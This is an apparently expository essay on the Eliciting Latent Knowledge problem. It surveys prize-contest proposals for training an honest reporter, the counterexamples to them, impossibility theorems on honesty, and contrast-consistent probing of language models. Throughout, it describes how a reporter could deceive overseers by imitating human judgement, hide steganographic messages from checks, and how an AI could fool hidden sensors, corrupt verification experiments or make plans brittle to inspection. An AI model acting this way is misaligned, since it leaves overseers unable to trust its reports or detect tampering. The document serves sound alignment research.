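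## Stronger checks and the reporters that would pass them

The Alignment Research Center's prize contest ran in January and February 2022. It received 197 proposals and awarded $274,000, in 32 prizes of $5,000 to $20,000 and 24 honorable mentions of $1,000. The judges had a new counterexample for each winning family of ideas, so a prize didn't mean that a proposal worked.

Some of these counterexamples need an extra assumption about the predictor or the vault. If a developer could show that the assumption is false for a real system, they would have a method worth trying. Most contest entrants proposed ideas the researchers had already considered. After the contest, one researcher still thought a worst-case solution was plausible, with perhaps a one-in-three chance.

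### A screen that goes up between two frames

Suppose a robber blocks the camera with a screen showing a film of the room with the diamond in it, then takes the real diamond. If the screen takes a second to go up, anyone watching the video will notice. The robber tries again, halving the time with each attempt. The tenth takes about two thousandths of a second and fits between two frames, so the video shows an undisturbed room.

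The direct translator gives nearly the same answers about the ninth and tenth attempts, because nearly the same thing happened in both. The human simulator reports that the diamond is gone in the first nine attempts and safe in the tenth. One prize-winning entry proposed penalizing a reporter for jumps like this.

The jump comes from inferring the state of the room from the picture. A small change in an effect can lead to a large change in the inferred cause, even if the effect varies smoothly with the cause. For example, a clock's hour hand moves smoothly, but if someone uses it to work out the hours since noon or midnight, their answer jumps from nearly twelve to zero as the hand passes the top.

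This check can do more than compare reports on two plans that nobody understands, a comparison the mirror-image reporter usually passes by giving the same false report on both. The owners know what happened in the ninth attempt, and a penalty on jumps lets them use that knowledge to check the report on the tenth.

To apply the penalty, the developers need a measure of how much the world has changed between two cases. The obvious one is how much the predictor's internal state has changed. For a question $q$ with a numerical answer, such as the diamond's height above the floor, a simple penalty on the reporter $R$ would be

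$$\frac{|R(q,z)-R(q,z')|}{\lVert z-z'\rVert}$$

for pairs of states $z$ and $z'$ that lie close together.

The Alignment Research Center's counterexample is a predictor that describes the world in sentences. Inserting the word "not" barely changes the text but can change whether it describes the diamond as being in the building. The direct translator's answers then change sharply between neighbouring states, and a human simulator's may change less.

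Developers could try to make the predictor learn a smoother representation, such as one in which each moment varies smoothly with the moment before. Such a representation may not exist, and the world itself can change abruptly. For example, a slight difference in a ball's speed can determine whether it clears a ridge or rolls back. The judges had not found any definition of smoothness by which the direct translator reliably beats the human simulator.

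The conditions for this counterexample are easy to meet, since even an honest account of a robbery will jump if the robber nearly drops the diamond. The owners could still use the penalty on sequences they chose themselves, like the one with the screen. But each sequence has to connect tampering they can see to tampering they cannot, and they may not know of such a sequence for an attack that relies on unfamiliar physics.

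### Keeping the video away from the reporter

A penalty on the computation the predictor must do before the reporter can answer works against the human simulator, which can't answer until the predictor has produced the video. Christiano and colleagues would also penalize the reporter's own computation. Otherwise the reporter could avoid the first penalty by reading only the predictor's inputs and redoing the rest of the predictor's work itself.

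The counterexample is again the careful robber, who steals only after rigging the camera. Suppose the predictor does one unit of work for each minute of the night. The robber finishes rigging the camera at minute 20 and decides whether to take the diamond at minute 60. The direct translator cannot answer until the predictor has done 60 units of work, but a bad reporter can answer "safe" after 20, because by then it is clear that the owners will never be confident of a theft.

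Training would favour this shortcut if it ever helped on the labelled examples. It would help on a night when the robber rigged the camera but left without the diamond, because "safe" is the correct answer and the bad reporter reaches it 40 units sooner. On nights without a rigged camera, the same reporter could translate honestly, so it would fail only when the robber rigged the camera and took the diamond.

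The extra assumption is that the predictor computes what the camera will show before it computes what happens to the diamond. A predictor that simulates events in order will do this whenever the tampering comes before the theft.

Many entrants looked for other ways to limit what the reporter reads. Some proposed penalizing it for each of the predictor's activations (the numbers inside the network) that it uses, or penalizing it if another network could reconstruct the video from those activations. A version of the careful robber defeats both methods if the reporter can choose what to read in each case, because working out what the owners will believe may take less information than working out what is true.

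The developers could instead let the reporter read only a small, fixed set of activations for each question. This might work if the predictor always kept the same kind of fact in the same place, as a grid simulation does. But a predictor might keep a list of claims in its own internal language, and a fact's position in the list might depend on what the predictor had detected earlier.

Another idea is to train many reporters, each on a random subset of the activations, in the hope that some subsets allow translation but not imitation. But if imitation requires far fewer activations than translation, almost every subset that allows translation may also allow imitation.

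Two winning entries would compress the predictor's state before the reporter receives it. The compressed state must contain enough information to answer a large set of questions, but not enough to reconstruct the video. A compressor can meet both requirements by imitating a human, encoding as briefly as possible only the answers a person would give after watching the video. The compressed state would then already contain the human's mistakes.

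Doing this in the obvious way, by listing every possible world, would take a lot of computation, so the Alignment Research Center had to assume that there is an approximation that takes much less. It conceded that compression does seem to make it harder for a bad reporter to pass. In practice, it expected the best compressor to translate honestly in some places and imitate a human in others.

### Answers that a second AI can use

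The idea that won the most prizes was to reward the reporter when its answers help a second AI with some task. In the most common version, the second AI tries to guess the predictor's activations. In others, it predicts later video, tampers with the sensors, or defends them. The direct translator's answers should help because they describe what the predictor has worked out. A reporter that uses the predictor's state only as a random seed should help much less, since recovering the state from its answers could take more computation than the second AI has.

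This reward would disfavor the mirror-image reporter, because its choice of story has no useful connection to what happened in the vault. To get the reward, it would have to encode a message in its choices.

Victoria Krakovna, working with Varma and Kumar, proposed a version in which the predictor must forecast the second half of the video by asking the reporter questions. The predictor learns by trial and error which questions to ask, while human-labelled examples keep the reporter's answers close to ordinary language. In situations that no human understands, a human simulator's answers would leave out facts that the predictor needs, which would make the forecast worse. But forcing all the information through questions and answers might make the predictor less capable. Krakovna and her colleagues suggest that this loss may be small if a high-level summary, such as whether the diamond is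 in the room, is enough for good forecasts.

All these versions are vulnerable because answers can carry information without being true. A reporter could hide a message in its choice of words, or in its answers to questions where the owners don't know the truth. Hiding a message inside something innocent like this is called steganography. Suppose there are 100 unrelated yes-or-no questions that the owners cannot answer, and the true answer to each is "yes" nine times out of ten. Honest answers carry about 47 bits of information in total, while a reporter that ignores the questions and uses its answers as a code can send 100 bits.

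The Alignment Research Center thought channels like these were almost always available, so it gave at most an honorable mention to proposals that could be defeated by them. The prize-winning proposals tried to close the channels. Some allowed only a few possible answers to each question, so that wording could not carry a message. Others added consistency checks, so that the reporter could not invent each answer separately.

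Varma and Kumar suggest penalizing long or unpredictable answers, along with questions and answers that do not sound human. They would measure unpredictability by entropy, the average number of bits an answer carries. When a reader doubted that steganography had such a simple solution, the reply was that an entropy penalty would discourage simple codes but would not solve the general problem.

The harder counterexample also passes the consistency checks. The reporter considers every complete account that a person would find compatible with the video, and encodes its message in its choice of account. Its answers are consistent because they all describe the same possible world. In the simplest case, it encodes the message in its answers about the far side of the moon, which are unconnected to its other answers. The owners can avoid this by asking only relevant questions, but they have to ask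 about tampering. Where tampering is possible, the video leaves many facts open, including whether any occurred, so the reporter's answer to the most important question can depend on which message it needs to send.

An entropy penalty would not help in the robber example. When the video shows the diamond, the direct translator and the mirror-image reporter each assign 98% probability to a different account and 1% to each of the other two, so both have an entropy of about 0.16 bits.

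The judges' counterexample works only if a reporter can efficiently encode information in its choice of a possible world. They called this a substantial extra assumption, which is why these entries won prizes. Consistency checks could help most here, because every added constraint makes such a code harder to compute.

One entrant objected that the counterexample does not apply if nobody rewards the answers for being informative. In this entrant's proposal, a model learns from the labelled cases to generate the predictor's state $z$ from a question $Q$ and its answer $A$. To answer a new question, the developers compare how well each possible answer accounts for the state they observe:

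$$P(A\mid Q,z)\propto P(A\mid Q)\,P(z\mid Q,A)$$

Sending messages would not lower the model's loss, which is lowest when the model matches the true distribution of states. The entrant also expected training to produce a simple rule that maps "diamond" to the predictor's representation of a diamond. The alternative rule would have to identify every scene in which a person would *say* there was a diamond.

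One of the judges agreed that this looked more promising than the versions that steganography defeats, but worried that a single answer gives so little information about a huge state that the model might never learn to use it. (A yes-or-no answer can save at most one bit on average.) The judge also suspected that a shortcut like the one in the careful-robber case would work here, but had not yet worked it out formally.

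In another proposal, the predictor hands part of its work to an assistant that reasons in human concepts. The reporter translates the predictor's state into those concepts and translates the assistant's results back. Although an honest description could save the predictor some work, a false one might save more. If the predictor needs the result of a long calculation, the reporter can describe a room with a computer in the corner running that calculation, and add that what happens next depends on the computer's output. The assistant will then do the calculation, even though the room described to it has almost nothing to do with the real one.

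Rewarding answers that help a human predict later video also favours the human simulator over a truthful reporter. The human simulator already has the whole predicted video, and it describes a world in which a person would ordinarily expect that video. A person would therefore predict the video better from its answers than from the truth.

### Changing the predictor's state

Abram Demski's entry was the only winner in its category. It creates cases in which the owners know the right answer because they chose it. The procedure is roughly as follows:

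1. Take an ordinary case and choose a question and a different answer to it, such as "no" to "Is the diamond in the room at ten minutes?"
2. Find the smallest change to the predictor's state that makes the reporter give this answer.
3. Recompute everything in the predictor that depends on what changed.
4. Ask the reporter other questions about the new state.
5. Have a human judge whether its answers are plausible, given the change.

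With the direct translator, the change in step 2 removes the diamond from the predictor's model of the room at ten minutes. After the recomputation, the diamond is also missing at eleven minutes, as people would expect. A human simulator answers from the video, so the smallest change might be to erase the diamond from the video frame at ten minutes. In the predictor's net, one frame doesn't cause the next, so the diamond still appears at eleven minutes, and the human simulator has to explain how it came back. The owners could also ask for a state in which the diamond is gone but the video looks the same, which an ordinary human simulator could not provide.

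This avoids a limit of earlier attempts to make better labels, which relied on somebody understanding a real plan. Here the owners know that the diamond is gone no matter how complicated the plan is.

The procedure works best if each answer depends on a small, fixed set of the predictor's variables. The Alignment Research Center doubts that this is possible in general, as it does for the methods that limit what the reporter reads. If the reporter's answers depend on scattered parts of the predictor, it may be hard to change one fact without damaging others.

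Cheating also becomes possible. The bad reporter watches one part of the predictor's computation, which the judges call the "signal". While the signal looks normal, the reporter imitates a human. If something has changed the signal, the reporter reads the change as a coded instruction, such as "suppose the diamond was gone at ten minutes". It then answers as a person would after watching the video and accepting that supposition.

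Writing this instruction into the signal is now the smallest change that produces the requested answer, since it can be much smaller than a realistic change to the events in the vault. Step 2 therefore selects it. The answers that follow pass every consistency test because they come from a simulated person reasoning sensibly about the supposition. The reporter can do all this without finding out where the real diamond is.

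Demski suggested penalizing a reporter that always looks for messages in the same place. That would catch the simplest version, but a reporter could spread its messages across the predictor. Another suggestion was to change only the predictor's inputs, such as the opening video, instead of editing its internal state. That would rule out internal states that no input could produce. But it might require larger changes, and an opening video has plenty of room for a hidden message.

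### Agreement among reporters

Developers could train many reporters, on different data or from different random starting points, and keep the ones that agree. Direct translators should agree because they describe the same events, but human simulators that imitate the same people will often agree too. If training produces nine human simulators and one direct translator, selecting for agreement will probably remove the translator. The Alignment Research Center adds that getting even one direct translator into the group would solve most of the problem.

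For a developer who had to manage a powerful AI with very little preparation, Christiano and colleagues recommend training a varied group of reporters and treating a plan as dangerous if *any* of them reports tampering. A reporter that does well in training but fails elsewhere is most likely doing something similar to imitating a human. So if a reporter says something alarming that a human would not have said, that is a reason to believe it, even if every other reporter disagrees.

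Researchers could train several reporters with different penalties, network designs and training procedures, using labels from people likely to make different mistakes. A penalty that accidentally favours human simulators would then spoil only some of the reporters. Researchers should also keep some of the labelled data from the predictor, so that it cannot reliably infer what the human evaluators can notice.

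The rule does little good if all the alarms are random. In the robber example, ten mirror-image reporters that choose their accounts independently would each report tampering in about 2% of the plans with X that show the diamond, so at least one would raise an alarm about 18% of the time. The other 82% of hidden thefts would go undetected, and a planner that searches thousands of plans would easily find one. Ten human simulators that choose at random would each report tampering about half the time, so together they would reject all but about one in 1,000 of these plans, including nearly all the ones that protect the diamond. A single direct translator in either group would catch every hidden theft.

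Christiano and colleagues warn that the argument for listening to a minority of reporters fails if training rewards any of them for saying alarming things or for merely being different. A reporter might then raise an alarm only to earn the reward. This makes it hard to combine listening to a minority with rewarding varied or surprising answers, which would otherwise be an easy way to get a varied group.

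Another set of prize-winning entries relies on agreement between successive reporters. The developers train a series of increasingly powerful predictors, each with its own reporter, and penalize large differences between one reporter and the next. For a small enough predictor, honest translation may be the simplest way to answer. Each later reporter then needs only a small update to stay honest, while switching to imitation would require adding a whole model of human reasoning.

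The counterexample is a predictor that develops a second way of predicting the world. In the Game of Life, for example, it might first track gliders as objects and later begin to track individual cells. It can give the new method very little weight at first, so its predictions change gradually. But the direct translator needs a complete translation of the new method immediately, and adding a human simulator may be simpler. The reporter could then tell the truth about anything the predictor represents in the old way and answer as a human would about the rest.

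### More sensors and new experiments

Other proposals try to give more evidence to the people who judge the answers. The Alignment Research Center's *Counterexamples to some ELK proposals* describes how several of these proposals could fail, but does not estimate how likely the failures are.

The simplest proposal is to install extra sensors, such as microphones or seismographs, that the predictor never has to predict. The people labelling the training examples see their readings, so they sometimes notice tampering that the camera missed. A better human simulator can still pass by predicting all the readings and answering as a person who had seen them would. It may detect the hidden sensors or infer them from the owners' past behaviour. It doesn't need to establish that a sensor exists, because it can answer as if the person had the readings.

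Defenders of hidden sensors replied that the owners control the training data and can leave out any mention of the sensors. The Alignment Research Center thought this would be difficult with an intelligent model, because a model that knows much about human civilization would almost certainly know that people can build microphones.

Another defence uses hidden sensors instead of a reporter. If the planner's score depends only on the camera, the planner gains nothing by fooling a hidden sensor as well, so it will not do so when that takes extra effort. The owners can then catch the tampering by comparing the two sets of readings. This defence is good against a plan that loads a recording into the camera's feed. It is much weaker against a counterfeit diamond, which fools every camera in the room, hidden or not. To catch the counterfeit, the hidden sensors would have to measure something it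 does not copy. A human robber may also have their own reasons to fool all of the sensors.

The comparison becomes less informative each time the owners use it. If they redesign the system after each mismatch with the hidden sensors and stop when the readings match, they may have selected a system that fools the hidden sensors too. Supporters thought the evidence would weaken gradually, so a few attempts might be acceptable. Critics wanted to treat any mismatch as a reason to start over.

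The owners could also train a model to predict what *any* sensor would show, given a description of it. They would install sensors at random to collect training data, then ask the model about many sensors they never built. But every description in training matches a real sensor. If the model can detect that a described sensor does not exist, it may treat the description as a false entry, and its prediction could then be meaningless.

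One contributor proposed training on doctored examples in which an absent sensor appears to keep working normally. The reply was that the model might learn to predict the process the owners used to fake the readings. Asking what an ideal sensor would show therefore leads back to the original problem of asking what really happened.

Even perfect predictions might not reveal tampering. The AI might have secretly built many tiny machines that replace the objects in the room with fakes. If somebody broke a fake egg, the machines could make a cracking sound and quickly produce a yolk. Less exotically, the AI might look for sensors and tamper with any it found. The correct prediction for an imaginary camera would then be a faked picture, because the AI would have tampered with that camera too if it existed.

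The owners could wait until a plan was finished and ask another AI to design an experiment to expose any tampering, perhaps by showing them how to build an X-ray machine. The experiment will fail if the tampering has also affected the equipment used to run it or the instruments that record the result. The AI that did the tampering might be able to corrupt all of these and still see and act, either by building other tools or by hiding the information it needs inside video that looks harmless to people.

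An AI told to find evidence of tampering could also propose an experiment that corrupts a working camera, and the owners would then see convincing signs that something was wrong. If this is possible in every situation, those signs are useless. Restricting experiments to steps that people understand would prevent this, but people would then be trying to outwit a much more capable system by themselves.

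A possible solution is to measure how many steps an experiment needs. Exposing existing tampering ought to take fewer steps than tampering from scratch, so a short experiment that produces suspicious results would count as evidence of tampering. In the Alignment Research Center's counterexample, an AI that spends $10N+100$ steps tampering leaves a situation that takes $N$ steps to undo. By this formula, the quickest tampering from scratch takes 100 steps. After 200 steps of tampering, exposing it takes only 10, so the test works. After 1,100 steps, exposing it takes 100, the same as the quickest tampering from scratch. After 2,100 steps, exposing it takes 200, so the vault looks less suspicious than an untouched one.

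The owners could instead return to altering a plan to see whether the camera then shows something impossible. This seems promising because a plan that fakes the picture probably has to specify that picture somewhere. The owners could also interrupt plans partway through, before the AI has destroyed the evidence.

These checks fail if any small change stops the tampering. As an extreme example, the AI could first compute a hash of its next 50,000 actions, a short code that changes if any of the actions does. It could then install a device that cuts the power to its motors unless its actions match the hash. Changing action 34,279 would then stop the motors and prevent the tampering, instead of making the camera show something absurd. A chaotic environment could have a similar effect without a device, because a change at step 17 might alter which actions are possible at step 140. If the owners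 reject every plan that resembles visible tampering, the planner can still choose covert plans that are brittle in this way.

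## Whether some false account always passes

The failures so far don't prove that a better check would fail too. Christiano and colleagues suspect that it would, and they give a short general argument. Call a complete set of answers, covering every question about every plan, an account. The argument then runs:

1. Suppose no false account could pass the checks. Any account that passed would be true, so the checks alone would determine the truth.
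2. But several consistent accounts usually fit the same evidence. To choose between them, people also rely on assumptions such as that simple models which have worked in the past will keep working.
3. So the checks alone don't determine the truth, and some false account passes.

The first premise is nearly true by definition, provided the true account passes. If the owners' own mistakes rule out the true account as well, nothing passes and the checks determine nothing. The larger problem is that a false account need not be dangerous. It could be wrong only about the far side of the moon and still be right about every theft. The argument implies that the checks cannot rule out every false account, but the owners need to know whether the checks can rule out the ones that hide tampering. The correlation check cannot, since the mirror-image reporter passes it while hiding nearly every theft.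 To show the same of a stronger check, somebody would have to find another example.

In the vault, consistency is less separate from assumptions about simplicity than the second premise implies. The consistency checks already use the owners' belief that objects stay put, which is a generalization from experience. Enough such beliefs might determine whether there was tampering, unless they fail for the unusual plans that a planner selects.

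### Reading a false story off a network

A result about interpreting neural networks supports the second premise. To argue that a network carries out some algorithm, researchers look for a map from the network's internal activity to the algorithm's variables. They test the map by replacing part of that activity with activity from a different input. The map passes if the network's output changes as the algorithm's output would. This test is harder to pass than a check for consistent answers, because the supposed variables must also affect the output in the right way.

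Sutter, Minder and colleagues (2025) proved in *The Non-Linear Representation Dilemma* that this test is uninformative if the map can be arbitrarily complicated, because any network then maps perfectly to any algorithm. The proof requires only fairly weak conditions, mainly that the network's layers keep different inputs distinct and can still produce every output. They also found such maps in practice, scoring 100% on a task that involves working out who receives something in a sentence, even with language models that had random weights and so had learned nothing.

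A reporter with unlimited freedom could presumably do something similar in the vault by reading a coherent but false story off the predictor's state. The parallel is loose, because Sutter and colleagues chose the algorithm in advance and fitted the map to it, while training only pushes a reporter towards whatever passes the checks.

The complexity of the map does carry information, since Sutter and colleagues found that simpler maps became enough for a perfect score as a language model trained. Allowing only linear maps also avoids the theorem, but works only if networks store facts linearly. *How Causal Abstraction Underpins Computational Explanation* (2025) mentions small networks with clearly non-linear representations, but reports no known example of a causal variable represented this way in a pretrained large language model. Sutter and colleagues think there is already strong evidence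 that some concepts are stored non-linearly. They conclude that without the linear restriction there is no principled way to balance a map's complexity against its accuracy.

Some methods make a language model's answers more accurate by making them more coherent, with no outside feedback. These methods already include a preference for simplicity, so their success isn't evidence against the second premise: it doesn't show that coherence is enough without simplicity. *Self-Improvement as Coherence Optimization* (Qiu, Ismail and colleagues, 2026) explains why they work. It describes them as searches for the behaviour that is most compressible and jointly predictable across contexts, and proves that such a search is equivalent to penalizing the length of the behaviour's description.

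*Coherence Mechanisms for Provable Self-Improvement* (2025) adds a different condition to coherence, closeness to the original model. Its method moves a model to the nearest one whose behaviour is coherent. This would not change a human simulator whose answers were already coherent, because it would already be the nearest coherent model.

Christiano and colleagues would like to combine consistency with simplicity. The reporter could specify a few facts about diamonds, such as that they are rare, hard and sparkly and occur in the earth's mantle, instead of spelling out how to recognize one in the predictor's terms. Training would then search a restricted family of functions for one that fits those facts. If that function also fitted everything else people know about diamonds, that would be evidence that it had correctly identified them. But the family has to exclude the human simulator, and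 Christiano and colleagues don't know whether a simple family that does so exists.

### A formal model of honesty

Friedl and colleagues published an impossibility theorem in June 2026 that makes part of this dispute precise. They describe the world with a causal influence diagram, a Bayes net with two extra kinds of variable. A decision is a variable whose value the agent chooses, and a utility is the score that training is meant to raise. Arrows into a decision show what the agent can see when it chooses. In the vault, the decision $D$ is the reporter's answer, and the arrows into it come from the question and the predictor's state.

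A policy gives the probability of each answer for each observation the agent might make. A shift changes the probabilities of one or more variables, for example when the planner starts to favour plans that load a recording into the camera's feed. Friedl and colleagues define an agent as a rule that assigns a policy to every shift, and they call it robustly capable if each of those policies earns the highest possible expected score.

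The model has one diagram for the real world, $\mathcal{M}^*$, and another for the agent's beliefs, $\mathcal{M}^A$. An answer is truthful if it gives the variable's actual value. It is honest if it gives the value the agent considers most probable. In symbols, the answer $y$ to a question about $Y$ is honest if, for every other possible value $\hat{y}$,

$$\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=y\mid \text{what the agent sees})\;\ge\;\Pr\nolimits_{\mathcal{M}^A}(Y=\hat{y}\mid \text{what the agent sees})$$

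A football referee who trusts linesmen with a 99% accuracy rate will sometimes repeat a wrong call. That referee is honest but not truthful.

A training strategy consists of a score, a way of collecting data, and an algorithm that turns an initial agent into a trained one. The score can depend only on what the developers observe. A strategy solves ELK if the trained agent can answer questions about the world, is robustly capable, and is honest, including about what the developers can't see.

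Friedl and colleagues assume that the agent and the developers use the same variables, that every question clearly refers to one of them, and that the agent is never wrong about what it sees. These assumptions leave out the hardest part of the vault problem, which is translating a predictor's unfamiliar variables into human ones. An impossibility result is therefore more striking, because it applies even when no translation is needed, but a favourable result is less useful, because it may not hold when translation is needed.

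### When rewarding truth also rewards honesty

One favourable result relies on an earlier theorem by Richens and Everitt about regret, the difference between an agent's expected score and the best possible one. An agent with low regret under every shift must have learned a nearly correct causal model of its environment, and the model's errors shrink in proportion to the agent's regret.

Suppose the agent's observations determine $Y$. A perfect model would give the true value a probability of 1, so a nearly perfect model gives it a probability close to 1. Once that probability is above one half, the true value must be the agent's best guess, so the honest policies are exactly the truthful ones. For example, if the error in the probability were at most ten times the regret, any regret below 0.05 would be low enough to guarantee this.

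The result holds for almost all diagrams with one decision and one utility, as long as the best policy depends on how the world is and the answer affects only the score. A reporter in training meets the last condition, but one at work in the vault does not, because its answer determines whether the owners carry out a plan.

Developers who could always recognize the truth could therefore train for honesty by rewarding true answers, but those who make mistakes may train for something else. Friedl and colleagues call a mistake learnable if, given what the agent sees, the evaluator's most probable verdict differs from the most probable truth. They prove that if training includes learnable mistakes, every robustly capable agent is dishonest, because agreeing with the evaluator earns a higher score than reporting its own best guess. Unpredictable mistakes need not have this effect.

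### The impossibility theorem

The main theorem assumes that the evaluator makes no mistakes in training but would make some under a shift that training doesn't include. It also assumes that the training strategy is indifferent between robustly capable agents, meaning that, as far as the developers know, it could produce any agent that performs optimally in training. Under these conditions, training may produce an "evaluation simulator" (a human simulator generalized to any evaluator) instead of an honest agent.

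The proof has five steps:

1. Define two goals. The first gives a point for the most probable true answer, and the second gives a point for agreeing with the evaluator.
2. The evaluator is always right in training, so both goals reward the same answers there.
3. Consider an agent that has a correct model of the world and pursues the second goal everywhere. In training, its answers are also optimal for the first goal.
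4. Because the strategy is indifferent, training may produce this agent.
5. Under the new shift, the evaluator is sometimes wrong. The agent then gives the evaluator's answer, although its own model makes another answer more probable, so it is dishonest.

Suppose the owners label 600 plans in which a trap visibly stops the robber and 400 in which the robber covers the lens with a crude photograph and takes the diamond. The planner later proposes 1,000 plans that load a recording, and the predictor gives each a 95% probability of theft. An evaluator who doesn't understand these plans sees the diamond on the screen and says it is there.

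| Plans | Evaluator's verdict | Honest reporter: true answers | Honest reporter: agrees with evaluator | Evaluation simulator: true answers | Evaluation simulator: agrees with evaluator |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 600 with a visible trap | There | 600 | 600 | 600 | 600 |
| 400 with a crude photograph | Gone | 400 | 400 | 400 | 400 |
| 1,000 with a recording | There | About 950 | 0 | About 50 | 1,000 |

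The labelled plans can't be used to tell the two reporters apart. Labelling the recording plans as well would be worse, because a reporter could learn the evaluator's mistake about them, and training would then favour the simulator.

The theorem rests mainly on the assumption of indifference, that training might produce any agent with a perfect record. If one of those agents is dishonest, training might produce it. The paper's abstract states the result more broadly, for every feedback-based strategy that depends only on behaviour. But a strategy that scores only behaviour might still favour honest agents, because of the network's design or the way gradient descent searches. The definition allows for this with the words "for all the developers know", since developers who can't show that training favours honesty can't be certain of getting it. The theorem therefore limits what developers can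 guarantee, but gives no estimate of how often training produces a dishonest agent.

### Same goal, different beliefs

In the impossibility proof, the agent's beliefs are correct but observers don't know its goal. *The Limits of Predicting Agents from Behaviour* (Bellot, Richens and Everitt, 2025) studies the opposite case, where observers know the goal and have to infer the beliefs.

In their example, a medical AI chooses between two treatments. It has learned exactly how each affects patients' blood pressure and the outcome it is trying to maximize. Doctors then want to use it for patients who also take a second drug, which fixes their blood pressure at one level. Two internal models fit everything anyone has observed. For these patients, the equations imply that the two treatments have expected scores of 0.2 and 0.8 under the first model, and 0.8 and 0.4 under the second. The AI would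 therefore choose the second treatment if it had the first model, and the first treatment if it had the second model.

Behaviour still rules out some beliefs. Without any data, the difference between the treatments could be anything from −1 to 1. The observations narrow the second treatment's advantage to between −0.4 and 0.8, which isn't enough to predict the AI's choice. With other data, the bounds can be tight enough to rule out a decision. Bellot and colleagues prove exactly when this happens for shifts that fix a variable's value, as the second drug does.

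Friedl and colleagues' favourable result avoids this ambiguity because it requires near-optimal behaviour under every shift, including the one with the second drug. Owners who can observe a reporter only on ordinary plans have less evidence than that. Even if the reporter's answers are all consistent, the owners may not be able to tell what it believes about an unfamiliar attack, and therefore whether it is answering honestly about that attack.

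### Whether cross-input checks escape the theorem

As stated, the impossibility theorem doesn't cover cross-input checks, because it assumes a score that compares each answer with the evaluator's best guess. The inconsistency penalty depends on many answers at once and needs no labels, so the owners can also apply it to the 1,000 recording plans. A reporter that answers correctly on all the labelled plans could therefore still do worse in training than an honest one.

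However, the theorem follows from a more general lemma, which covers any score based on what the developers observe. The inconsistency penalty is such a score if we treat all the answers in one round of checking as a single large decision, because it depends only on those answers and a human's judgement of them. The lemma's proof then requires a dishonest reporter that does as well as possible on the labels and the penalty together.

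If the penalty works as intended, the human simulator no longer qualifies, but the mirror-image reporter can take its place in the proof. If the penalty ignores the tiny correlation between the mirror-image reporter's reports of tampering and its reports of a successful defence, that reporter scores the same as the honest one, and a training strategy that favours neither may produce either.

The lemma applies to a cross-input check only if some false account passes it, in which case training on behaviour alone can't guarantee honesty. This leaves open the question Christiano and colleagues asked, whether some false account always passes. Neither they nor Friedl and colleagues prove that one does for every useful check.

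The theorem would not apply if training also penalized the reporter's computation, because two reporters that give the same answers could then receive different losses. The outcome would depend on whether honest reporting takes less computation than cheating.

### Whether training would find it

It is easy to construct false accounts that no sensible training method would produce. Christiano and colleagues give the example of a reporter that answers correctly except in 2022, when it says "banana". If all the training data comes from other years, this reporter makes no errors in training. Christiano and colleagues set such cases aside because they expect ordinary regularization to eliminate them. A counterexample in their research game needs a bad reporter that training could plausibly select.

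In *Safety from Honesty in a Disinterested AI Predictor*, Bengio, Richardson and colleagues (2026) base a safety argument on the difference between which solutions exist and which ones training finds. Their proposed system, Scientist AI, would estimate the probability that statements about the world are true. Its training data would distinguish facts, such as direct measurements, from records of what people said. To explain why a guard wrote "the diamond is safe", the system would have to treat whether the diamond really was safe as a separate unknown, and training would not reward it for agreeing with the guard.

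The training loss is zero only when every estimate matches the Bayesian posterior, the probabilities that follow from the data and a set of starting assumptions. No rival account then passes, because the starting assumptions distinguish between accounts that consistency alone cannot separate. One suggested assumption is a preference for causal models with short descriptions. Friedl and colleagues think their results apply to systems like Scientist AI, but their theorem requires that different accounts score equally well, which a loss with a single minimum is meant to prevent.

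Real training stops before it reaches the minimum, and dangerous predictors may exist at every loss above zero. Bengio and colleagues therefore bound the probability that training has produced one by step $t$:

$$\Pr(\text{dangerous predictor at step } t)\;\le\; C_{\text{bad}}\times R_{\text{shell}}$$

$R_{\text{shell}}$ is the largest fraction of predictors that are dangerous at any level of loss, among the random predictors from which training might start. $C_{\text{bad}}$ is the largest factor by which training increases that fraction. If at most one in a billion were dangerous at any level of loss, and training made dangerous predictors at most 1,000 times more common, the probability would be at most one in a million.

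These numbers are illustrative, and the inequality is useful only if both factors are small. Bengio and colleagues argue that $R_{\text{shell}}$ is small because serious harm would take many coordinated errors, which random predictors rarely make. They expect $C_{\text{bad}}$ to be small because training never rewards a predictor for the effects of its answers.

Neither reason applies well to a human simulator trained on the vault's labels. The simulator follows one simple rule, answering as a viewer would, and so gives a false "yes" for every hidden theft. Its errors are therefore coordinated, although nothing in its training targeted theft. Training on human labels also directly rewards agreement with human judgement, which could make $C_{\text{bad}}$ large even though no reward depends on what happens to the diamond.

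Scientist AI avoids that reward, but its internal variable for "the diamond is in the room" could still come to mean "a viewer would say the diamond is in the room". Bengio and colleagues argue that a wrong meaning like this would fit the rest of the evidence less well or take longer to describe. They treat this as an assumption to test by experiment, for instance by comparing the system's answers about a fact with its answers about what people say. They acknowledge that they only partly address ELK, because a network might hold beliefs that it can't express as statements in human language. The vault's predictor could be such a network if it represented the tampering only in ways that no human statement can express.

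## Experiments with consistency in language models

Experiments can partly answer whether training would settle on a false but consistent account. Since 2022, researchers have used consistency to look for what language models know, without giving the method any correct answers. Unlike in the vault, the researchers nearly always know the correct answers themselves, and the models mostly don't know more than the researchers do. The researchers can therefore easily see when consistency has led to something other than the truth, but their experiments don't show what would happen if nobody could check.

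### A probe trained without labels

*Discovering Latent Knowledge in Language Models Without Supervision* (Burns, Ye and colleagues, 2022) introduced contrast-consistent search (CCS). The method searches a language model's internal activity for a feature that, like truth, holds for exactly one of a statement and its negation. Burns and colleagues expected few other features to have this property.

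CCS starts from yes-or-no questions such as "Are cats mammals?" The researchers write each question $q$ twice, once followed by "Yes" ($x^+$) and once by "No" ($x^-$). They run the model on both texts and record its activations at the end of each. The "Yes" texts all differ from the "No" texts in their last word, which is an obvious but useless difference. To remove it, the researchers subtract the average activations of the "Yes" texts from those of each "Yes" text, and do the same for the "No" texts with their own average.

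They then train a probe, a small function that takes a weighted sum of the activations and converts it to a number $p$ between 0 and 1. This number should represent the probability that the text is true. Training leaves the language model as it is and only adjusts the probe's weights, to lower the average over all questions of

$$L=\big[p(x^+)-(1-p(x^-))\big]^2+\min\{p(x^+),\,p(x^-)\}^2$$

The term in square brackets is zero if the two probabilities add up to 1. A probe could achieve that by always outputting 0.5, so the other term adds a penalty unless at least one of the probabilities is close to 0. To answer a question, the probe averages $p(x^+)$ and $1-p(x^-)$, and the answer is "yes" if the average is above 0.5.

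Here are some possible results for the question "Is the diamond on the pedestal?"

| $p(x^+)$ | $p(x^-)$ | Consistency term | Confidence term | Loss | Answer |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0.9 | 0.2 | 0.01 | 0.04 | 0.05 | Yes (0.85) |
| 0.5 | 0.5 | 0 | 0.25 | 0.25 | Undecided (0.5) |
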